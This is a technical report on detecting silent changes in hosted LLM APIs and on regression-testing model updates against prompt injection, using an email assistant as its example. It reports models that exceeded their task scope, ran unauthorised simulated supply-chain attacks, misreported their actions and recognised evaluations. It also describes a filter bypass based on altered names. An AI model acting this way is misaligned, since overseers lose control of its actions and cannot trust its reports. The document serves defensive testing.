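An S of 1.0 means that tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely. This strict threshold limits false alarms on noisy endpoints but misses smaller changes.

Chauvin and colleagues first tested the statistic on 290 deliberately altered copies of five open-weight models. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that used longer responses. Hourly tracking at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, while the other two methods would cost $332 and $146.

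The results for live endpoints varied by provider:

| Provider | Endpoints | Total tracking time (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

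The overall rate is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six suspected changes in 6.9 years of tracking, but none were found. If changes occur independently, this puts the upper limit for OpenAI at about 0.43 per endpoint per year.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Their weights are public, but each host chooses its own serving software and numerical precision. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate changes.

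Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The method cannot identify the cause of a change or its effect on safety. A shift in the tokens that follow "x" could come from new weights, new hardware or an edited system prompt, and the model could have become more or less likely to follow instructions in an email. The method could also miss an important change. If a provider updates only a safety classifier that runs beside the model, the token probabilities may stay the same. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the security tests, but the absence of one does not show that old test results still hold.

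### Inputs near a tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes in LLMs served through APIs from the text of their responses alone. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response. The method doesn't need log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned.

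At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. When two tokens are almost tied, tiny variations in the computation decide between them, so the same input produces different responses on different runs. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, so that only one of the responses appears.

With two candidate tokens, the probability of choosing the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

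where g is the first token's lead in the model's raw scores and T is the temperature. Suppose an update changes g from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to over 99.99%, and a few samples are enough. If the first token had already led by a wide margin, it would have appeared every time both before and after the update.

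Chauvin and colleagues find near-ties by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one response. They sample each of these 50 times for reference and three times at every later check. An unchanged tie gives three identical responses a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). They therefore use five inputs, which reduces the probability of this happening by chance on all of them to about 0.1%.

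This method is about 30 times cheaper than the next-best text-only method. It costs roughly $2.20 a year per endpoint, which is more than tracking log probabilities, but it works on more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues found usable inputs for more than three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they surveyed.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. An operator who had tuned a warning on the old model would have been using it on the new one, even though the application still requested the old model by name.

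Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. But the two studies used different endpoints and methods, so the difference does not show that changes have become more frequent.

### What providers disclose

Operators would depend less on outside monitoring if providers announced every change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the extent to which providers do this. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without corresponding public disclosure. It can involve the model weights, the system prompt, a safety classifier or the routing of requests.

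They scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, using public documents and ordinary access to the services. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. Meta scored lowest, with 8, and OpenAI highest, with 23. Some of the individual results were:

| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
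| Give models dated or versioned names | 9 |
| Publish a changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publish numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot used in safety tests | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall consider even this disclosure partial because some of Anthropic's published results come from other internal versions. An operator who reads a good injection score in a provider's report therefore has to trust that the score applies to the model behind the API.

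Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host other developers' models. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so an attack success rate measured on one may not hold on the other. Replicate, another host, labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents. A tester who records the code can later check that the service is still running the same version, so this kind of verification is technically possible for at least some services.

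One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring them. The scores measure only disclosure and do not indicate how often a company changes its models.

Independent testers also face contractual limits. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or prohibit competitive uses so broadly that the ban might cover benchmarking.

### Grok's system prompt

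Someone inside a company can also change its model's instructions. On May 14, 2025, someone altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot on X without authorisation. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the change led the chatbot to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa.

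Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent unreviewed edits and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's responses around the clock. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. Chauvin and colleagues count a third incident that year, which xAI blamed on a faulty update.

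Better training on the instruction hierarchy would not have prevented the May incident, because the new instruction came through a channel the model is supposed to obey. A detector that scans incoming messages would not have checked it either. Similarly, anyone who can edit the email assistant's system prompt can delete the ban on forwarding, so the operator needs to control and record changes to the prompt as carefully as changes to the code.

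### Three faults at Anthropic

Faults in the serving software can change a model's responses without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, the request router sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic.
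- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in a reply to an English prompt.
- A change to the code that selects tokens exposed a hidden compiler fault, which sometimes removed the likeliest token from consideration. An earlier workaround had been masking the fault, and engineers had removed it because they believed that they had fixed the underlying problem.

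About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and later messages in the same conversation were then likely to go there too. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

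An operator's tests would probably have missed the early routing fault as well. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 100 independent test requests have a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. Even if every misrouted request failed its test, the measured failure rate would rise by less than one percentage point on average. Hourly tracking of log probabilities would do little better, since a day's 24 requests have only about an 18% chance of including a misrouted one, and that request would have little effect on the average.

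Anthropic describes lower response quality but does not report any effect on resistance to injection. The case is therefore evidence that a hosted model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, but it is not evidence that a security defence failed.

### A word filter in a released product

In January 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that users of Microsoft Designer, an image generator, were making sexual images of celebrities. The tool refused prompts that contained certain names and sexual terms. Users got past these refusals by slightly altering the names and describing scenes without sexual words. Microsoft then strengthened the tool's protections.

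The theory predicts this gap for any filter weaker than the model behind it. A published case like this proves the gap existed but cannot show what share of forbidden requests the filter had been stopping.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Developers' system cards report on the tests of a new model and allow some comparisons between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and obedience to restrictions in separate sections, which is useful because a new version can improve on one and get worse on another.

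OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Sol was tested without its production safeguards, so the 48% may overstate how often it would have done this in a product. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of trials.

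The UK's AI Security Institute found a change in the opposite direction. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

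Both results can be right, since the tasks and forbidden actions differed. But an operator who read only one would conclude that the update had either solved the problem or made it several times worse. Neither test involved an email assistant, so the operator would still have to measure how often the new model forwards messages at a stranger's request.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded the scope of its task without checking with the user, and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

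Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but sometimes used external tools even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope. One possible explanation for the unsafe behaviour is that training a model to persist through obstacles may also teach it to exceed its limits. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. The news reports describe types of failure without giving rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

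In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, November 17, 2026). Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

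According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in the first tests, and OpenAI then adjusted which requests they refuse. OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions on cybersecurity help and acknowledged that these block some legitimate research. An operator whose product handles security questions could therefore see more refusals of harmless requests after the update. The decline in jailbreak resistance is a good reason to check whether the models also resist prompt injection less well, though it does not establish that they do.

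Test scores may also be a less reliable guide to the newer model's behaviour in use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model follows its limits more carefully when it recognises a test, it will do worse in a real mailbox than its scores suggest.

### Counting failures in use

An operator who counts incidents in a live product avoids the problem of artificial tests, but the count depends on more than the quality of the defence:

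noticed failures = attacks × attack success rate × share of successes that someone notices

Usually the operator knows only the number on the left. Suppose the email assistant receives the same number of attacks each month before and after an update:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 60 |
| Share noticed | 50% | 10% |
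| Noticed failures | 10 | 6 |

The attack success rate could triple from version A of a model to version B while the operator sees fewer incidents. This could happen if version A usually mentions in its summary that it has forwarded a message and version B usually doesn't. A decline in how accurately a model reports its actions, like the one OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, can therefore hide a decline in security.

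The number of attacks is also uncertain, so a rise in incidents may mean that the model has become weaker or only that more people are attacking it. Even when the number of attacks is known, a count of incidents does not identify the cause. Anthropic needed weeks to separate three faults with similar effects, even though it had full access to its own systems, including the router and serving code that an outside operator cannot see.

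Published cases are also a biased sample. Users could easily notice Thai characters in an English reply or a chatbot that kept returning to South African politics, but a private email forwarded to a stranger may leave no visible sign in the conversation. Companies also choose what to disclose, and Anthropic noted that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. The operator of the email assistant can find some hidden failures by comparing the mail server's log of sent messages with users' requests.

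## A test procedure to run before a new version or defence is deployed

A test before deployment can miss a weakness because its attacks are too familiar or because a good average hides one bad result. Each step below guards against one such failure. The example is the email assistant, whose operator must decide whether to replace model version A with version B.

| Step | Failure it would catch |
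|---|---|
| Fix the snapshot, prompt, filters and grader | A new grader or a moved alias looks like a change in the defence |
| Test every surface form on every version | One weak language disappears in a high average |
| Keep whole families and languages out of tuning | A defence works only on the kinds of attack its developers used |
| Pair each class of attack with hard-benign inputs | A defence blocks a language or topic instead of attacks |
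| Run both versions on the same cases | Version B acts on attacks that version A resisted, although the total improves |
| Run each defence on and off | A warning no longer helps, or does harm |
| Attack version B adaptively | Old attacks fail but new ones work |
| Release in stages and keep monitoring | The service changes later, or attackers find untested wordings |

### Setting up the comparison

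*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on regression tests for models that judge videos, defines the system under test as the model version together with its preprocessing, scoring code and test settings. Changing any of these creates a new version. The email assistant's operator therefore records the dated model snapshot, the system prompt, the blocklist and the grader, and changes only the model.

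The operator chooses six classes of surface form and collects 250 attacks and 250 hard-benign emails for each, making 12 slices and 3,000 cases in total. Nobody has used the Swahili cases or the imitation tool output to tune the blocklist or the warning, so these two classes are held-out families.

An attack case passes if the mail log shows no forwarded message. A harmless case passes if the assistant summarises the email correctly. The same grader judges the summaries from both versions.

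The operator also runs version A twice to see how many flips to expect from chance alone. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed cases in one run and 8 in a repeat, but gave the same verdict both times in only 11.

### A paired test on one slice

Suppose the results for the Swahili attacks are:

| | Version B resists | Version B acts | Total |
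|---|---|---|---|
| Version A resists | 210 | 18 | 228 |
| Version A acts | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Total | 215 | 35 | 250 |

Version A resists 91.2% of the attacks and version B 86.0%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference, using only the 23 attacks on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally robust, each of these attacks would be as likely to favour one version as the other. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 is then

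p = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + … + C(23,5)] / 2²³ = 2 × 44,552 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.011

where C(23,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 23 attacks. An unpaired test, which compares only the totals of 228 and 215, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The paired test is more sensitive because it controls for the difficulty of each case, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes in its comparison of a Yiddish language model with Llama.

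### Twelve slices and a release rule

The results for all 12 slices might be as follows. Each slice has 250 cases, and a negative flip is a case that only version A passes:

| Class | Attacks passed, A | Attacks passed, B | Negative flips | Harmless passed, A | Harmless passed, B | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite requests (English) | 226 | 241 | 4 | 243 | 245 | 2 |
| Imitation tool output (English) | 220 | 238 | 5 | 240 | 241 | 3 |
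| Spanish | 224 | 237 | 3 | 242 | 244 | 1 |
| Swahili | 228 | 215 | 18 | 236 | 238 | 4 |
| Altered spelling | 219 | 236 | 6 | 238 | 240 | 3 |
| Encoded text | 222 | 230 | 5 | 237 | 236 | 4 |
| Total | 1,339 | 1,397 | 41 | 1,436 | 1,444 | 17 |

Version B passes 94.7% of all cases and version A 92.5%, so the average favours the update.

When 12 slices are tested separately, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is up to 46% even if nothing has changed, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.0042. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. *XREPOTEST* (2026) used Holm's method for 90 comparisons between models that write software tests and found 56 significant differences. The Swahili decline, with a p-value of 0.011, is not significant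 under either method.

An operator who blocks an update only after a statistically significant decline would therefore release version B. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) tests this rule on simulated updates in which one slice had declined slightly more than the tolerance, with 512 cases per slice. The rule allowed the harmful update in 92.7% of trials with one slice and 99.7% with 32. The rate rose because the correction for testing multiple slices made harm harder to detect as their number grew.

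The alternative is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any decline is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. Under this test, the harmful update was released in 2.6% of trials with 32 slices. The test needs no correction for the number of slices, because an update must pass on every slice, so adding slices gives a harmful version no extra chance of release.

With a tolerance of five percentage points, the email assistant's operator can use a simple version of this test:

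*Release version B only if every slice has at most six negative flips.*

If version B's true pass rate on a slice had fallen by more than five points, more than 5% of cases in that slice would be negative flips. A random sample of 250 would then have at most about a 3% chance of containing six or fewer. Version B meets the rule in 11 slices but has 18 negative flips on the Swahili attacks, so the operator keeps version A, however much version B improves on the other slices.

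The rule can also reject a good update. If 1% of cases in every slice were negative flips, version B would pass all 12 tests about 85% of the time, but at 2% only about 4% of the time. Random variation alone could produce that many flips. If the second run of version A also breaks the rule, the operator needs several runs per case and a test of the difference in pass rates.

For scores between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues give a general lower bound on the true change:

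measured change − 2 × √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of cases and α is the accepted risk of a wrong release. With 250 cases and α = 0.05, the bound is 15.5 points below the measured change. Two versions with identical measured scores would need about 2,400 cases per slice to meet a five-point tolerance. The rule of six flips needs fewer cases because it uses an exact calculation for pass-or-fail results.

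Both tests assume that the cases in each slice are independent and represent the inputs the operator cares about, so 250 rewordings of ten attacks would not be enough.

After a failed test, the operator might write a better warning for Swahili emails, but has to test it on new cases, as with any defence chosen using development attacks. When Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the significance level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

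Losses within the tolerance can also add up. Four updates that each lose just under five points could together lose almost 20, so the operator should compare each new version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

### Defences, adaptive attacks and staged release

The operator runs all 3,000 cases on version B again without the warning to find out whether it still helps. Testing the blocklist needs no extra runs, because the application can record each match but still pass the email to the model. The operator can then calculate the results with and without the blocklist from the same responses.

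After settling on a configuration, the operator runs adaptive tests. The operator gives an automated attacker the same number of attempts on each version and includes the held-out language. The tests run for several hundred rounds because some defences in earlier studies failed only after more than 200.

The first stage of release can use real mail without risk to users. Version B processes copies of incoming emails, and the application records its tool calls without executing them. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, shows how to compare two versions on such traffic with little human labelling. If both versions take the same action on an input, they are equally right or wrong about it, so

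change in error rate = share of inputs only B gets wrong − share only A gets wrong

and the change can be no larger than the share of inputs on which the versions disagree. If that share is below the tolerance, nobody has to label anything. Otherwise, people label only a sample of the disagreements.

In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. The others needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled a random sample of all inputs. The method remains valid even if the operator checks the results continuously and stops early. The largest language models in the tests had 1.4 billion parameters and performed classification tasks. The guarantee does not cover open-ended responses graded by a judge, so it could apply to the email assistant's decision to send a message but not to the quality of its summaries.

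Low disagreement on ordinary mail is also weak evidence of security. If one email in 1,000 contains an injection, version B could act on every injection and still differ from version A on only 0.1% of emails. Real traffic therefore cannot replace the attack slices.

Next, the operator gives version B to a small share of users. If the assistant receives 2,000 attacks a month, version B would receive about 25 in a week with 5% of users. At an attack success rate of 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 53%, and nobody may notice it. This stage therefore limits the damage but gives a poor estimate of the risk. The operator keeps version A ready, watches for changes in the hosted service, and reruns the slices after any alarm.

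### Compatibility gates

Several published proposals formalise parts of this procedure. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers write a contract with measurable requirements, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails a requirement. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of one set of tests, format all its data correctly, and have no security violations. Deployers can set such limits even if version A is no longer available for comparison.

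Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. They found formatting failures that an overall score could have hidden. They also saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one test the next day, and suggested that the provider had changed its infrastructure. Random variation could also explain the change, since identical prompts gave different results in their repeated runs.

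They acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by intuition and have no method for judging whether a set of tests covers enough behaviour. *Alteron* (2026) automates a similar gate for text classifiers, which could include injection detectors. It compares versions on a fixed set of texts and can block a release, but its published evaluation covers only three updates of small language models.

### Certificates for a declared range of change

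An update can meet every accuracy requirement and still change behaviour that nobody intended to change. In Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, the developer declares before training which inputs the update should affect, and publishes a hash, a short code that would reveal any later edit to the declaration. After training, the developer runs both versions on the same traffic and measures the leakage:

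leakage = probability that the decision changes, for inputs outside the declared range

The inputs don't need labels, because the test counts every changed decision, whether the change is good or bad. If no decision changes in 451 randomly chosen inputs, the developer can certify that leakage is at most 2%, with a 5% risk of error.

Ordinary updates exceeded even a 5% limit on leakage, meaning changed decisions on subjects outside the training. Medical training changed 22.1% of one Qwen model's decisions on medical questions, but also 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects. Accuracy on those other subjects rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would not have detected the change. Usama and Qadir reduced leakage to between 1.4% and 3.3% by training the model to keep its previous decisions on a sample of other prompts.

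These tests are the largest of any proposal here, with models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but they used mainly multiple-choice questions. One update had an overall leakage of 5.3% but changed about 90% of decisions in one group of inputs, so important groups need their own certificates. No update could be certified on open-ended chat. Even the unchanged models gave substantively different responses to 11–21% of prompts when the software processed those prompts in different batches.

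An operator cannot declare what a provider intends, but could use the method for their own changes. Before writing a new warning for Swahili emails, the email assistant's operator could declare that it should affect only those emails, and afterwards count the other emails for which the assistant's decision about whether to send changed.

### Provable bounds on updates

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate in advance how far a developer can change a model's weights without breaking a requirement. They look for a region T around the current weights such that

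average loss on the protected task ≤ δ, for every set of weights in T

where δ is the highest acceptable loss. Any later training can then propose new weights, and the method moves them to the nearest point inside T. The guarantee holds for any training data or training method, but it requires access to the weights and a random sample of the protected task. It also needs a score with fixed limits, such as accuracy.

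The calculation tracks the highest and lowest values that each layer of the network could produce. These ranges widen with every layer, so in a deep network the safe region may allow almost no change to the early layers. For language tasks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested only a single linear layer on top of a fixed model's text representations. The method might therefore suit a small detector of that design, but it has not been applied to a model as large as an email assistant's main model. The guarantee also would not cover replacing the fixed model.

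The proposals differ in what they need and how far researchers have tested them:

| Proposal | Main requirement | Largest language test |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility gates | Limits that the deployer chooses | 25 prompts, by hand |
| Non-inferiority on every slice | Both versions run on the same independent cases | None; simulations and small digit classifiers |
| Declared range of change | A range fixed before the update | 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions |
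| Provable bounds | Access to the weights | A linear layer on a fixed model |

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who adapts, because each applies to a fixed set of tests or a fixed distribution of inputs. In the digit tests by Zhang and colleagues, the procedure kept the old model in every run, even when further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. There were only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, too few to show that accuracy had not fallen on any digit.

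### Costs

The email assistant's fixed tests take 12,000 runs, in four sets of 3,000: two on version A, one on version B with the warning, and one on version B without it. The price depends mainly on how much work each run involves. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates $5–15 per run for a complex agent task, or $25,000–75,000 for 50 scenarios with 100 runs each. But the 7,605 runs in the paper's own experiments cost $227, about three cents each. The email assistant's tests would cost about $360 at three cents a run and $60,000 at $5 a run.

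Bhardwaj reduces the number of runs with sequential testing, which stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction, and reports a 78% saving. He also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", so a team that runs out of money does not have to treat weak evidence as a pass. His claimed 100% saving applies to reanalysing recorded runs, which can reveal gaps in old tests, but recordings of one version cannot show how another will behave.

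A small operator can use fewer cases if they accept more false rejections. With 59 cases in a slice and no negative flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is just under 5%. But if 1% of cases were negative flips, version B would pass all four such slices only about 9% of the time. If it failed, the operator would need another set of cases and a retest plan they had fixed beforehand.

Disabling the send function while the assistant handles mail from strangers may take less work than testing the assistant more thoroughly, because ordinary software tests can check the restriction.

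### Test sets that leak into training

Public attack collections reduce the work of testing, but models may already have trained on them. *Gate AI* (2026) states that well-known injection datasets almost certainly appear in the training data of the models that modern detectors are built on. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one of ProtectAI's detectors scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped public data and 0.000 on an unseen set. The unseen set tests jailbreaks, so some of the drop may come from the change of task.

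The amount of leakage varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models a few examples from a test set and checked whether they wrote out others that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. If version B has trained on an attack collection and version A has not, a paired test will count the memorised cases as an improvement.

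*FictionalQA* (2025) describes two common responses, constantly renewing test sets and keeping them private. The email assistant's operator can do both by writing some new attacks for each update and never publishing them. If results improve much more on the public cases than on the private ones, that would suggest leakage, though the private cases may also be harder. Sending private cases to a hosted model exposes them to the provider, so the operator should check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them.

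### Short notice and no early access

Many developers change models only after the old one has stopped working. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations from retired models happened after the retirement. The share was higher when providers had given less notice.

An operator can run the slices on version A as soon as it enters service and store every response, so that the paired test needs only new runs on version B. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, describes forced migrations about every 12 months and uses the old model as the standard for acceptable quality. A yearly schedule gives operators time to write the cases before the provider announces a retirement date.

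The release rule also assumes that the operator can keep version A if version B fails. Once the provider retires version A, the operator has to use another model or run version B with fewer permissions. For the email assistant, fewer permissions could mean removing the send function until version B passes.

Most operators cannot test a new version before its public release. They can pin the old snapshot and begin testing on release day, but only the provider can offer earlier access or keep both versions available for longer. Providers could also run operators' private tests on a candidate model and return the results for each slice, which would help small companies that cannot negotiate early access.
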